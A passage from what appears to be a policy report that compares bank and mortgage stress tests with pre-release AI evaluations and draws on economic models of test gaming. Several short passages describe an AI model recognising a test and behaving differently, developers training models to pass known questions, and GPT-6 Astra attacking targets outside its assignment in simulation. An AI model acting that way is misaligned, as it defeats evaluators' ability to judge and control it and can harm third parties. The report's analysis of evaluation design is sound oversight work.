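| OFHEO's original | Actual path (18% fall) | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted, with credit scores and other new variables | OFHEO's scenario | Second quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted, with credit scores and other new variables | Actual path | By the third quarter of 2006 |

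The stale model thus delayed OFHEO's warning by five quarters, and the mild scenario delayed it by three. Frame and colleagues criticise the assumption that prices would rise at first, but they do not blame OFHEO for failing to imagine an 18% fall, which had no precedent in the national price indices and surprised most of the market. A regulator that prepared for every conceivable disaster would demand so much capital that the cost could exceed the benefit.

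Even the best version in the table would have given a clean result until shortly before the bust. The test covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised against modelling future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. Even with a warning late in 2006, OFHEO could have made mortgages scarcer and deepened the crisis by forcing the companies to shrink or raise capital quickly.

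The law may explain why OFHEO left a failing model alone. It required OFHEO to take public comment on the test and give enough detail for anyone with the right data to run it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Mark Kinsey, its acting director, testified in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box." After that, any material change meant another round of comment, clearance by other agencies and republication. The companies could also plan around a known formula and had less reason to develop their own judgement of risk.

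OFHEO was also politically weak. It depended on Congress for its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4m on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, a clause in its initial 2005 budget withheld the money until the agency had a new director.

The publication rule and the lobbying both discouraged changes, so this case cannot show how much harm publication did by itself. A regulator with a secret model and the same budget might have been just as slow to change it. And Frame and colleagues could rerun the test only because OFHEO had published it.

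### The American test of 2009

In February 2009 the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banking companies. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls it as improvised to restore confidence in the banks. Barr worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve.

Supervisors assumed that the economy would shrink by 3.3% in 2009, that house prices would fall by 22% that year and another 7% the next, and that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. In May they announced that ten of the 19 banks together needed $185bn more capital. Those ten had already raised or earned all but $75bn of that since the end of 2008. The supervisors published a figure for every bank, and Bank of America had the largest remaining gap, about $34bn.

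The ten banks had six months to raise the money. The Treasury offered to supply it to any bank that could not get it from investors, and only GMAC, a car lender, needed this help. Frame and colleagues call the offer critical to the perceived credibility and success of the exercise.

Judge partly attributes the test's rigour to this offer, which served as a backstop. In *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), she argues that a test during a crisis is useful only if it is robust, relevant and disclosed.

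The pandemic allows a rough comparison. The Federal Reserve published its 2020 scenario before the virus took hold. Unemployment in the scenario peaked at 10%, but the actual rate passed 14% in April. The Federal Reserve added calculations for several kinds of pandemic recession, but in June it published only combined results for these, so outsiders could not see which banks would do worst. It had no new fund for banks that fell short and instead limited payouts at all the large banks. Judge found meaningful weaknesses in this approach. The pattern fits her argument, although the Federal Reserve was also less sure in June 2020 what the economy would do next, which is another reason to be careful about naming banks.

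### From judgement to formula

The Federal Reserve made the test annual, and for years a bank could fail it either because its capital fell too low in the scenario or because the Federal Reserve distrusted its planning and made a "qualitative objection". In 2014 Citigroup stayed above every minimum capital ratio, but the Federal Reserve still rejected its plan to pay more to shareholders because it doubted that Citigroup could project losses across its global business.

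Banks complained that they couldn't know in advance what would satisfy the examiners. The Federal Reserve dropped the qualitative objection for most large banks in 2019 and for the rest by 2021. Between those two changes, it introduced the stress capital buffer. Examiners still assess a bank's planning, but no longer as part of a public pass-or-fail test.

All 32 banks passed in 2026. The losses projected in Federal Reserve (2026) include about $200bn on credit cards, $160bn on loans to businesses and $75bn on commercial property. Loan losses were higher than in the previous test, but the combined capital ratio fell less because banks were earning more interest and the scenario assumed a smaller drop in interest rates.

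Large banks then paid out more in dividends and share buybacks than in the previous record year, 2019, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report from a Chinese financial news site. Sweet (2025), in *Big banks all pass the Fed's less vigorous stress tests*, described a similar sequence a year earlier. The 2026 test left every bank's capital requirement unchanged, so the record payouts may not have depended on passing it. The result may have reassured directors and investors, or the banks may have had capital to spare and waited for a convenient date to announce the payouts.

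When every bank passes a stress test, the result also doesn't reveal risks that the scenario left out. In a deep recession, interest rates usually fall, which raises the value of bonds that banks already own. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rates rose and its bonds lost value. The Federal Reserve had not yet begun to stress-test that bank, but its main scenario for 2022 would not have exposed the problem because it had rates staying low.

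### Publishing the Federal Reserve's models

For most of the test's history, the Federal Reserve kept important details of its models secret so that banks could not adjust their balance sheets to suit the models. Banks called the results subjective, and the industry sued in 2024. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve Board invited comment on the models, a step towards the rules it approved in September 2026. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* that the disclosures cover equations, variables and other technical details. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said they would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework".

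Her side reasonably complains that this is unfair, because the projected losses determine whether a bank must hold billions of dollars more, and a bank cannot prove there is a mistake in a calculation it cannot see. The industry's two main associations also argue that openness will make the tests more accurate and let banks plan their capital more prudently.

Barr, who voted against the changes, set out the opposing case in ten points a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He expects banks to shift into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. In an invented example, a model projects a 3% loss on a class of property loans on which a bank's own staff expect to lose 6%. If the bank moves $50bn into those loans from others on which both estimates are 6%, its projected losses fall by $1.5bn but its real risk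 stays the same. Other banks can read the same model and buy the same loans, so the whole system may become concentrated in the assets whose risks the model most underestimates. Barr also expects banks to neglect their own risk management and to hold less capital above the requirement once they can predict it.

He also predicts that the models will ossify, as OFHEO's did, because every material change needs a public review. And he expects each round of comment to push requirements down, because banks will object to the assumptions that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them.

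The evidence for ossification is stronger so far. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from the decision to keep the existing capital buffers until 2027, saying that it froze them at outdated levels and was the stagnation he had warned of. A single pause during a changeover is much less serious than OFHEO's failure to update for years. The Federal Reserve also has advantages that OFHEO lacked, since it funds itself without annual appropriations and now has a fixed time each year for proposing changes.

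The scenarios show little sign of a ratchet. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes that the Federal Reserve Board made several changes in response to comments and newer data, but the Board described the final scenarios as substantially similar to the proposed ones. The models are more contentious. Barr calculated that the proposed versions for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, worth roughly $115bn. A bank whose buffer is well above the floor would see its capital requirement fall by the same number of percentage points.

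The Board replied that a revised model of banks' revenue would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last because the revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic. In September 2026, the Board approved the final rules and said they would not materially affect overall requirements. It also asked for comment on how to improve its modelling of non-interest income, so the part of the package meant to keep requirements from falling was still changing.

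Barr's strongest argument is that the Federal Reserve Board should have asked whether disclosing its models was a good idea before disclosing anything. The Board can publish a secret model later, but once it has published one, banks will know how it works until the model changes materially.

Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, 鲍 reports. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the model, but they would also have less reason to fear the result, and creating that fear was the point of tying capital to the test.

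### The European tests

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5bn. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, the two Irish banks in the test, both passed. Four months later Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, in large part because of its banks. The Irish central bank then ran a tougher test, using an outside firm's estimates of loan losses. In March 2011 it found that the same two banks needed €18.5bn of capital, more than five times the shortfall the earlier test had found across all 91 banks.

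The new European Banking Authority ran the next test, and in July 2011 it failed eight of 90 banks, which were short of capital by €2.5bn in all. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender to local governments, passed easily, with a core capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario against a pass mark of 5%. In October Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4bn, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee the rest of the group's borrowing. Dexia had relied on short-term loans that nervous lenders stopped renewing. The test set a pass mark for capital but not for the cash a bank would need to repay such loans.

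Both tests also did little to test for the danger that worried investors most, a default by a European government. The 2010 scenario included a fall in the price of government bonds, but banks had to count the loss only on bonds they held for trading. They kept most of their government bonds in the banking book, where assets meant to be held for years stay at their original value unless the borrower is expected to default, and the scenario assumed that no European government would default.

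A bank might hold €20bn of a troubled government's bonds, €4bn of them for trading. If the scenario cuts bond prices by 20%, the bank counts a loss only on the bonds held for trading, which comes to €0.8bn. But it would lose €10bn if the government defaulted and repaid half of what it owed.

In 2011 the authority made banks set aside some money against government bonds in the banking book, based on the governments' credit ratings, but again it did not assume a default. In March 2012 Greece's private creditors gave up 53.5% of the face value of their bonds. European governments had created a rescue fund in 2010 to prevent such a default, and investors would have taken a default scenario as a sign that officials doubted their own promise. The authority partly made up for the omission by publishing each bank's holdings of government bonds, so that anyone could assume a default and recalculate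 the results.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had a different incentive in 2014, because it was about to become the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks and would have to answer for any problems it overlooked. It first checked the banks' records, which the earlier tests had largely accepted without checking, and found that 130 banks had overvalued their assets by €48bn. Using the corrected figures, 25 banks failed the review and were short of capital by a total of €25bn. Twelve of them had already raised enough that year to cover their shortfalls.

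This review still assumed that no government would default, and it did not include falling consumer prices, although the euro area had them by December. Banco Popular passed, but in June 2017 the authorities had to sell it to a rival for one euro after depositors withdrew their money. Because that happened almost three years after the review, it is weaker evidence against the test than Dexia's collapse after three months.

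The ECB's tougher approach is consistent with both Judge's argument and the simpler idea that testers are stricter when they will have to deal with the banks' problems themselves. But by 2014 the panic over government debt had also eased, and banks could raise capital from investors again. A supervisor with the same incentives might have hesitated to publish the same results in 2011.

### Bank tests and AI release gates compared

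| Point of comparison | Bank and mortgage tests | AI release gates |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenario | The supervisor, sometimes within limits set by law | Mostly the developer, with outside specialists |
| Who runs the model or test | The supervisor in the US; in Europe the banks, under common rules and with official checks | Mostly the developer; outside evaluators run some tests |
| What a fail costs | More capital, limits on payouts, or a public order to raise money | Extra safeguards, restricted access or a delay, usually as the developer decides |
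| Whether a remedy is ready | Public money in 2009; little that was certain in Europe in 2010 and 2011 | Filters or an older model, if the developer has prepared them |
| How often the test is repeated | Every quarter for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; every year or two for US banks | Before a major release, and sometimes during training or internal use |
| What is published | US results for each bank, and now the models | The results a developer chooses, apart from what the law requires |
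| Past crises to calibrate it | Many recessions and housing busts | Very few serious incidents, and none of the worst kinds |

Pre-release AI evaluations resemble the European stress tests of 2010 and 2011 more than the American ones. European banks calculated their own losses with their own models, and national officials who had reason to protect those banks checked the work. A developer that tests its own model before a launch has at least as much freedom to choose its methods, and often no official checks its calculations. The Irish central bank and the ECB both got harsher results when they brought in outsiders or re-examined the banks' accounts, which is a reason to give outside evaluators the underlying data rather than a finished report.

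Frequent testing provides less protection than it appears to. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed 24 times because OFHEO repeated the same test with the same old financial model each time. Clearing each new AI model by comparing it with an older one carries the same risk. AI evaluations also have a problem similar to that of loans made after a stress test, since a model can gain new tools after its evaluation that let it do things the testers never saw.

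The Treasury's backstop has only a partial equivalent for AI models. In 2009 the Treasury could offer any bank the same remedy, capital, because it covers losses on mortgages and credit cards alike. Capital also helps when the test scenario is wrong. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than supervisors had assumed, and the capital the banks had raised was still useful. But a filter that blocks requests about pathogens does not help against a cyberattack, so a developer that tests for the wrong danger may have no protection against the one that occurs.

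Bank losses are also all measured in money, so a supervisor can add $200bn on credit cards to $75bn on commercial property, subtract the total from capital and compare the remainder with a minimum. AI evaluations measure different things, such as how much extra help a model gives an amateur making a weapon and how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in simulation. These results have no common unit and can't be added, so a developer has to judge each danger separately and decide how much of each to accept for the benefits of release.

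Supervisors can check their models against a long record of recessions and loan defaults, though the OFHEO case shows that such a record can go out of date while everyone still trusts it. AI developers must rely more on experts' opinions about attacks that have not happened. Those opinions can be right, but developers have few past cases to help them judge beforehand which experts to believe.

The last difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, without help from anyone at the company. Accurate records of its behaviour during the test would then not show what it does afterwards. Bankers who know the date and method of a test can buy a temporary hedge or rearrange the balance sheet, but mortgages default at the same rate whether or not a supervisor is examining them. An examiner with accurate records therefore has a good chance of detecting what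 the bankers did.

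## What economic theory says about designing a test

A pass is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a test passes 10% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test passes 20 of the dangerous models and 760 of the safe ones, so the chance that a model with a pass is dangerous is

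20 ÷ (20 + 760) = 2.6%.

Now suppose that a deadline or a financial interest makes the testers less thorough, and the test passes 50% of dangerous models instead of 10%. The chance becomes

100 ÷ (100 + 760) = 11.6%.

The pass still carries some information, because the chance that the model was dangerous was 20% before the test. But a model with a pass is now more than four times as likely to be dangerous, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the share of models that pass rises only from 78% to 86%. For a developer that tests 50 models, that is about 43 passes instead of 39, a difference that could easily be luck.

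The value of a pass also depends on what share of models are dangerous to begin with. If half were, a model that passed would still have a 9.5% chance of being dangerous after the thorough test and a 34.5% chance after the hurried one. A test that was good enough for one generation of models may therefore be too weak for the next if more of them are dangerous, even when the testers run it just as carefully.

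Economists have studied how to design a test when the people involved have a stake in the result. Four of their models of bank stress tests deal with secrecy, public backstops, the choice of scenarios and the tester's reputation. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but not how large any effect is in practice. The figures in the examples below are invented, except for estimates taken from the papers themselves.

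### Whether to publish the test

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether a supervisor should show banks the model it will use to test them. In their set-up, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, but the supervisor has only a rough estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because other people bear much of the damage if it runs short of cash. It passes automatically if it buys the safe asset, but if it buys the risky one, it passes only when the supervisor's estimate is above a pass mark that the bank knows in advance. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and is also harmed in some way, such as by a fall in its share price.

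An example adapted from theirs shows the trade-off. A bank chooses between a safe asset that pays $100 and a risky one that pays $200 in normal times. In a crisis, which has a 20% chance of happening, the risky asset pays $90 if it is good and $10 if it is bad. In either case, the bank's shortage of cash in the crisis does $350 of damage to others. Compared with the safe asset, a good risky asset earns the bank $78 more on average, and a bad one earns it $62 more. The expected damage to others is $70, so society gains $8 on average from a good risky asset and loses $8 from a bad one. Half of the risky assets are good. The supervisor's model passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

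If the bank can see the supervisor's estimate, it buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is a pass, even if it knows the asset is bad. Society's average gain is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 8) − (0.5 × 0.3 × 8) = $2.00.

If the estimate is secret and failing costs the bank $100, a bank with a bad asset expects to lose about $51 by gambling on a pass (0.3 × 62 − 0.7 × 100), so it buys the safe asset. A bank with a good asset expects to gain $42 and goes ahead. Society's average gain rises to $3.20 because the bank now uses what it knows about its asset.

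But secrecy can deter banks from good investments. If failing costs $400, even a bank with a good asset won't invest, and society gains nothing. The supervisor can correct this by making the test easier, as the last row of the table shows.

| Cost of failing | Good assets that pass | Bad assets that pass | Society's gain if the estimate is public | Society's gain if it is secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
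| $100 | 80% | 30% | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| $400 | 80% | 30% | $2.00 | $0 |
| $400 | 95% | 60% | $1.40 | $3.80 |

Leitner and Williams prove that keeping the test secret is always better than publishing it in full if the supervisor can set the pass mark freely. Publication can be better if the pass mark is fixed, or if one pass mark has to serve very different banks. Suppose one bank would lose $10 by failing and another would lose $2,000. If either test in the table is kept secret, the first bank gambles on bad assets and the second avoids good ones, so publication does better.

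A supervisor can also reveal part of what it knows. Leitner and Williams (2023), in the published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find that partial disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk. The supervisor could announce that it approves of an asset when its estimate is very high, and otherwise stay silent. A bank that hears nothing becomes more careful. However, banks will buy an approved asset even when they know it is bad.

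The argument applies only if the tester can keep something secret from the party being tested. A developer that tests its own model can meet this condition if its safety staff keep the test questions from the people who build the model. Leitner and Williams suggest that a company's board might similarly keep its opinions from a manager who is preparing a plan, then reject the plan if it looks poor.

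The federal government's classified benchmark for cyber capabilities fits the theory better, but the government keeps both the questions and the pass mark secret. Leitner and Williams's argument supports hiding the questions but publishing the pass mark, because the bank in their model knows the pass mark and lacks only the supervisor's estimate.

Leitner and Williams make two other assumptions that fit AI badly. The first is that the bank knows its asset perfectly and acts on that knowledge, which is why secrecy works. The case for secrecy is weaker for AI because developers are often unsure what a new model can do, and a developer that knows no more than the tester would be as likely to hold back a safe model as a dangerous one. The second assumption is that publication doesn't change the accuracy of the supervisor's estimate. An AI developer that has seen the questions can train its model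 to do badly on exactly those questions, so that dangerous models pass more often, which is a reason to keep the questions secret.

### Who can afford bad news

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) starts by contrasting the American stress test of 2009 with the weaker European ones that followed. It describes two risks for a government. If the government reveals that a bank is weak, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. If it reveals nothing, investors can't tell sound banks from weak ones and charge all of them a high interest rate, so the sound banks refuse to borrow and give up good investments. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car.

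Suppose 60 out of 100 banks are sound. Depositors run on any bank they think has less than a 40% chance of being sound. Investors must think the chance is at least 80% before they offer an interest rate that sound banks will accept. Each bank could make an investment worth $1bn to the economy. A run on a weak bank costs the economy $2bn, because the bank has to sell its assets in a hurry and can't invest. Weak banks that escape a run will borrow at any rate, since they have little left to lose.

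If the government publishes nothing, every bank has a 60% chance of being sound. There are no runs, but 60 sound banks do not invest and the economy loses $60bn.

With a more informative test, the government could name 25 of the weak banks. Sixty of the other 75 are sound, which is exactly 80%, so investors lend to all 75. Depositors run on the 25 named banks, which costs $50bn. The government would gain nothing by naming more weak banks, because lending has already recovered and each extra name would start another run.

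A vague test sorts the banks into two groups of 50. The first contains 40 sound banks and the second contains 20, which is just enough to prevent a run. Every bank in the first group invests. The only loss is $20bn, from the 20 sound banks in the second group.

The vague test is best without public money, but a government that can guarantee deposits may do better by naming the weak banks. Suppose each guarantee is expected to cost taxpayers $1bn, and raising taxes also damages the economy in proportion to the square of the amount raised. For a government in good financial shape, raising $25bn does $6.25bn of damage. For one in poor shape, the same taxes do five times as much damage, and its best option after naming 25 banks is to guarantee 20 and let five collapse.

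| What the government publishes | Loss with no guarantees | Loss for a government in good shape | Loss for a government in poor shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60bn | $60bn | $60bn |
| Two broad groups | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| The names of 25 weak banks | $50bn | $6.25bn | $30bn |

Only the government with strong finances should name the banks. More generally, Faria-e-Castro and colleagues prove that a government with stronger finances discloses at least as much as one with weaker finances, and sometimes more.

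They also find that the weaker government can spend more if it strongly dislikes risk and does not know how many banks are sound when it chooses the test. A government that can't afford a wave of runs then reveals nothing and subsidises lending instead. In one of their numerical examples, this costs more on average than an informative test with deposit guarantees, but the government accepts the extra cost to avoid the worst outcome.

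The economists Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner give a different reason for holding some results back, which Faria-e-Castro and colleagues summarise. Disclosure can stop banks from insuring each other against losses. If one of ten banks will lose $10bn and nobody knows which, all ten can agree to put in $1bn each to cover the loss. Once a test identifies that bank, the other nine have no reason to join.

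The part of the theory about runs does not apply well to AI. Telling the public that a model is dangerous does not make it more dangerous, unless the announcement includes details that help attackers, so a vague verdict is less justified. The developer still has a private reason to prefer vagueness, because a clear verdict that the model is dangerous could drive away customers or investors.

The point about backstops applies better to AI. A developer with a fallback, like the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had ready, can tolerate a harder test, while a developer without one has an incentive to avoid finding problems. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues observe that governments would probably struggle to conceal stress test results, so the best way to keep them from the public is not to produce them.

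The lemons problem may also arise among developers. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to have run the thorough test or the hurried test from the start of this section. They should then estimate a 7.3% chance that a model that passed is dangerous. If the developer ran the thorough test, the chance is really 2.6%, but the developer gets no credit for the difference and has less reason to pay for that test. An outside check that revealed which test each developer had run would help the careful ones.

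Faria-e-Castro and colleagues take the banks' risky borrowing as given and do not ask whether the promise of a rescue encourages more of it. A public backstop for AI could encourage risk in this way, because developers might build more dangerous models if a government compensated them for ones that failed.

### Which questions teach the tester most

A supervisor also has to choose the hypothetical disaster. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2023) treats this as a learning problem. The supervisor doesn't know how exposed each bank is to risks such as falling house prices, so it describes one or more scenarios and each bank reports what it would lose. The supervisor uses the reports to update its beliefs and then decides how to intervene.

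An extreme scenario makes a bank's exposure show up more clearly in its losses. It also takes the bank further from anything in its records, so its estimate contains more error. Parlatore and Philippon assume that beyond some point the error grows faster than the information. Let *s* be the assumed fall in house prices, in units of 10%, and let the variance of the bank's error be 1 + *s*⁴/16. If the supervisor's initial uncertainty about the exposure has a variance of 1, the share of it that the test removes is

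*s*² ÷ (*s*² + 1 + *s*⁴/16).

Testing a 20% fall removes 67% of the uncertainty, while testing a 10% or a 40% fall removes only 48%, so the most severe scenario is not the most informative.

The value of a question also depends on what the supervisor would do with the answer. If the supervisor believes that a bank has almost no exposure to a risk, it is unlikely to intervene, and if it is nearly certain that the exposure is large, it will intervene whatever the bank reports. Asking is therefore most useful when the supervisor is unsure how large the exposure is. Questions about exposures that tend to occur together are also valuable, because an answer about one is evidence about the others.

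The value of a stress test also depends on how the supervisor can intervene. A supervisor might expect a bank to lose $40bn in a recession without knowing whether the losses would come from loans on offices or homes. If its only tool is a capital requirement, it will demand $40bn either way, so finding out won't change its decision. If it can limit one kind of lending, it needs to know which kind to limit. Parlatore and Philippon fitted their model to American data on banks' credit losses and found the same pattern: new information added relatively little to the choice of capital requirements. With targeted interventions, well-designed scenarios were worth roughly as much to society as a 10% cut in the cost of bank capital, though that estimate depends on the assumptions behind it.

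Most remedies for a dangerous AI model, such as filters on particular subjects, are targeted. Detailed information should therefore be worth more for a release decision than for setting a bank's capital requirement, and testers should try many kinds of task rather than rely on one standard set. They should also concentrate on the dangers where a result could change the decision. If a developer plans to put cyber filters on its next model whatever the tests show, another test of whether the model needs them is a poor use of a short testing period.

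AI evaluations also involve a trade-off over extreme scenarios. A full simulation with novices is closer to the feared harm than a set of biology questions, but it usually has few participants and a noisy result. The formula is less helpful here because in Parlatore and Philippon's model, a bank's losses grow in proportion to the shock, so a supervisor can learn about a severe scenario from a moderate one. But an AI model may fail at every moderate version of a task and then succeed at a harder one when someone gives it a new tool.

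Parlatore and Philippon also assume that banks answer the supervisor's questions truthfully, although banks need not volunteer other information. They argue that lying would require many employees to cooperate and that the supervisor can compare banks with one another. They do worry that a bank's staff may accept a loss estimate that looks fine but investigate and revise one that looks bad. If the supervisor knows the average size of the resulting bias, it can correct for it. For example, if banks understate losses by 10% on average, a reported loss of $90bn suggests a true loss of $100bn.

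Staff at an AI developer could easily fall into the same habit by rerunning a test only when its score is alarming. Correcting for this would be harder, because there are few leading developers to compare and few known cases of a model that passed and later turned out to be dangerous.

### A tester with a reputation to manage

Unlike the testers discussed so far, the supervisor in Shapiro and Zeng's *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (2020) may give a false verdict for the public's benefit. The supervisor tests the same bank twice, and the bank isn't sure whether the supervisor is lenient, strict or strategic. A lenient supervisor passes every bank, and a strict one fails every bank. A strategic one weighs the benefits of lending against the damage from defaults, and knows that its first verdict will affect what the bank does next.

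If the strategic supervisor wants more lending, it may pass a weak bank so that the bank expects leniency and lends freely. If it wants less risk, it may fail a sound bank as a warning. Either result misstates the bank's condition, even though the supervisor has no financial interest in the bank.

The bank's expectations can then trap the supervisor. Say that half of all banks are sound, and that the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that the supervisor is lenient, 20% that it is strict and 60% that it is strategic. If strategic supervisors judge honestly, they pass half of all banks. After a pass, the bank should put the chance that its supervisor is lenient at

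0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 40%.

If strategic supervisors also fail half of the sound banks to look tough, the chance that a pass came from a lenient supervisor rises to 57%. If they fail every bank, it is 100%, since only lenient supervisors pass anyone. The tougher a bank expects a strategic supervisor to be, the more a pass suggests leniency, and the more risk the bank takes after passing. This makes a strategic supervisor even less willing to pass a sound bank. Shapiro and Zeng show that a harsh regime and an honest one can each sustain itself this way, and that when both are possible, society does better under the honest one. The same can happen with a regime that is too soft.

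The final version of *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2024) traces the losses to tests that lose credibility or become self-fulfilling. In the 2020 version, the self-fulfilling outcomes would disappear if the supervisor could commit in advance to how it will use its findings, although the supervisor might still choose a rule that was somewhat soft or tough. An AI developer or a government tester could make a similar commitment by announcing before a test which results would stop a release.

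A tester may also have more than one audience. In *Information Management in Banking Crises*, Shapiro and Skeie describe a regulator watched by both depositors and banks. Depositors may run if they doubt that the regulator will support a bank, but banks may take too much risk if they are sure that it will. An action that reassures depositors can therefore encourage banks to take too much risk. A government body that tests AI models has a similar difficulty if it wants the public to trust approved models and developers to fear that their next model will fail.

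Shapiro and Zeng's theory fits AI testing in that the same few testers deal repeatedly with the same few developers, and both sides remember earlier tests. But a bank in their model can't refuse the test or choose who runs it, whereas federal testing of AI models is voluntary and developers usually pick their own outside evaluators. A tester that wants to be invited back has another reason to be lenient and much less reason to build a reputation for toughness. In the model, being too lenient and being too strict are similar risks, but when developers choose the tester, excessive leniency is more likely.

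### When the developer chooses how hard to test

All four theories assume that the tester is separate from the bank and wants what is best for society. A developer that tests its own model meets neither condition. A short calculation shows how far its choice can differ from the one that is best for society.

Return to the two tests from the start of this section. The thorough one catches 40 more of every 100 dangerous models than the hurried one, and 20% of models are dangerous, so it stops an additional 8% of all models. Suppose that it costs $40m more, that releasing a dangerous model earns the developer $1bn, and that the model then does $10bn of harm. Leaving aside any benefit to users, the thorough test is worth

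0.08 × ($10bn − $1bn) − $0.04bn = $0.68bn

to society as a whole. The developer makes a different calculation, because it counts only the share of the harm that it would pay for itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or fines. If that share is 5%, or $0.5bn, choosing the thorough test costs the developer

0.08 × ($1bn − $0.5bn) + $0.04bn = $0.08bn.

The developer would choose the thorough test on financial grounds only if it expected to bear at least 15% of the harm. If it expected to bear less, it could decide that a few more weeks of testing are not worth the money, without anyone falsifying a result.

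A company will test more than this calculation predicts if its managers care about the harm for its own sake or fear that one disaster would ruin its reputation. The calculation also leaves out competition, which reduces testing by making each week of delay more expensive.

A penalty can close the gap. In this example, an expected penalty of $1bn for releasing a dangerous model would raise the developer's loss to $1.5bn, the point at which the thorough test becomes worth running. If the developer had only a one in four chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $4bn. Leitner and Williams reach an extreme version of this conclusion for banks. A supervisor with complete control over the cost of failing could get almost everything it wanted by making that cost enormous, keeping its estimate secret and passing nearly everyone, because hardly any bank would dare to put forward a bad asset.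 They consider such control unrealistic. A fine for a false pass also requires someone to discover that the pass was false, and after a cyberattack it may be hard to prove which model the attackers used.

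## Studies of banks, auditors and drug reviewers under pressure

Economic theory predicts that people will bias a test when they gain from a particular result, but not by how much. Researchers have estimated the size of the effect in fields where they could check one figure against another. In an experiment in India, auditors were far less likely to falsely report pollution readings as legal once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Some European banks seem to have adjusted their loss models to get milder stress test results, though the size of the adjustment is uncertain. The evidence that deadlines make drug reviewers miss dangers is weaker because it comes from few drugs.

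### European banks and their own loss models

European banks project their own losses in stress tests and can change their models from one test to the next. Supervisors compare the projections with the output of their own model and discuss changes with the bank. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) investigated whether banks had changed their models between the 2014 and 2016 tests in ways that suited them.

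The two economists, who work at the Federal Reserve, could not see the banks' models, so they estimated them from figures the European Banking Authority publishes. These give each bank's projected loss rates by country, separately for companies and households, and the growth, inflation and unemployment assumed in each scenario. The economists estimated how each of 50 banks projected losses from a given recession, once for 2014 and once for 2016. They could then apply either year's estimated models to either year's test. The table gives the banks' total projected credit losses in the adverse scenario.

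| Loss models | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| From 2014 | €254bn | €237bn |
| From 2016 | €387bn | €179bn |

Each year's models produced lower losses on that year's own test than the other year's models did. If the banks had simply moved to safer borrowers, the 2016 models should have produced lower losses on both tests. With their old models, the banks would have reported €58bn more in losses in 2016, an increase of about a third. In a summary published a month later, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs put the increase at around 28%.

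Differences between banks support the same conclusion. The banks whose projected losses rose most under the new scenario also had the largest reductions from changes to their models. If the new scenario raised one bank's losses by 10% more than another's, the first bank's model changes typically lowered its losses by about 13% more, after allowing for changes in the riskiness of its loans. Model changes also tended to reduce losses more in a bank's larger loan portfolios, where they have the most effect on its total losses.

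The gain was small for the average bank, at 1.7% of its highest-quality capital, but averaged 15% for the ten banks that gained most. A bank with $120bn of capital, like the example at the start of this report, would have reported about $2bn less in losses with the average gain and $18bn less with the larger one. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used the results when they set capital requirements for the following year.

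Investors seem to have noticed the model changes. In the two days after the results came out, share prices and the cost of insuring debt against default both rose more for banks whose model changes had cut their losses more. If investors had believed that the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Both increases make sense if investors expected supervisors to let these banks hold less capital and pay more to shareholders.

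### Gaming or estimation error

Part of this pattern could come from Niepmann and Stebunovs's calculation. They estimate the losses that a bank's 2014 model would have projected for the 2016 scenario, then use that estimate to measure both the effect of the new scenario and the effect of the new model. If the estimate for one bank is €2bn too high, the new scenario appears to have added €2bn more to the bank's losses than it did, and the new model appears to have removed €2bn more than it did. Enough errors of this kind would make it look as if banks had offset the scenario even if none had tried.

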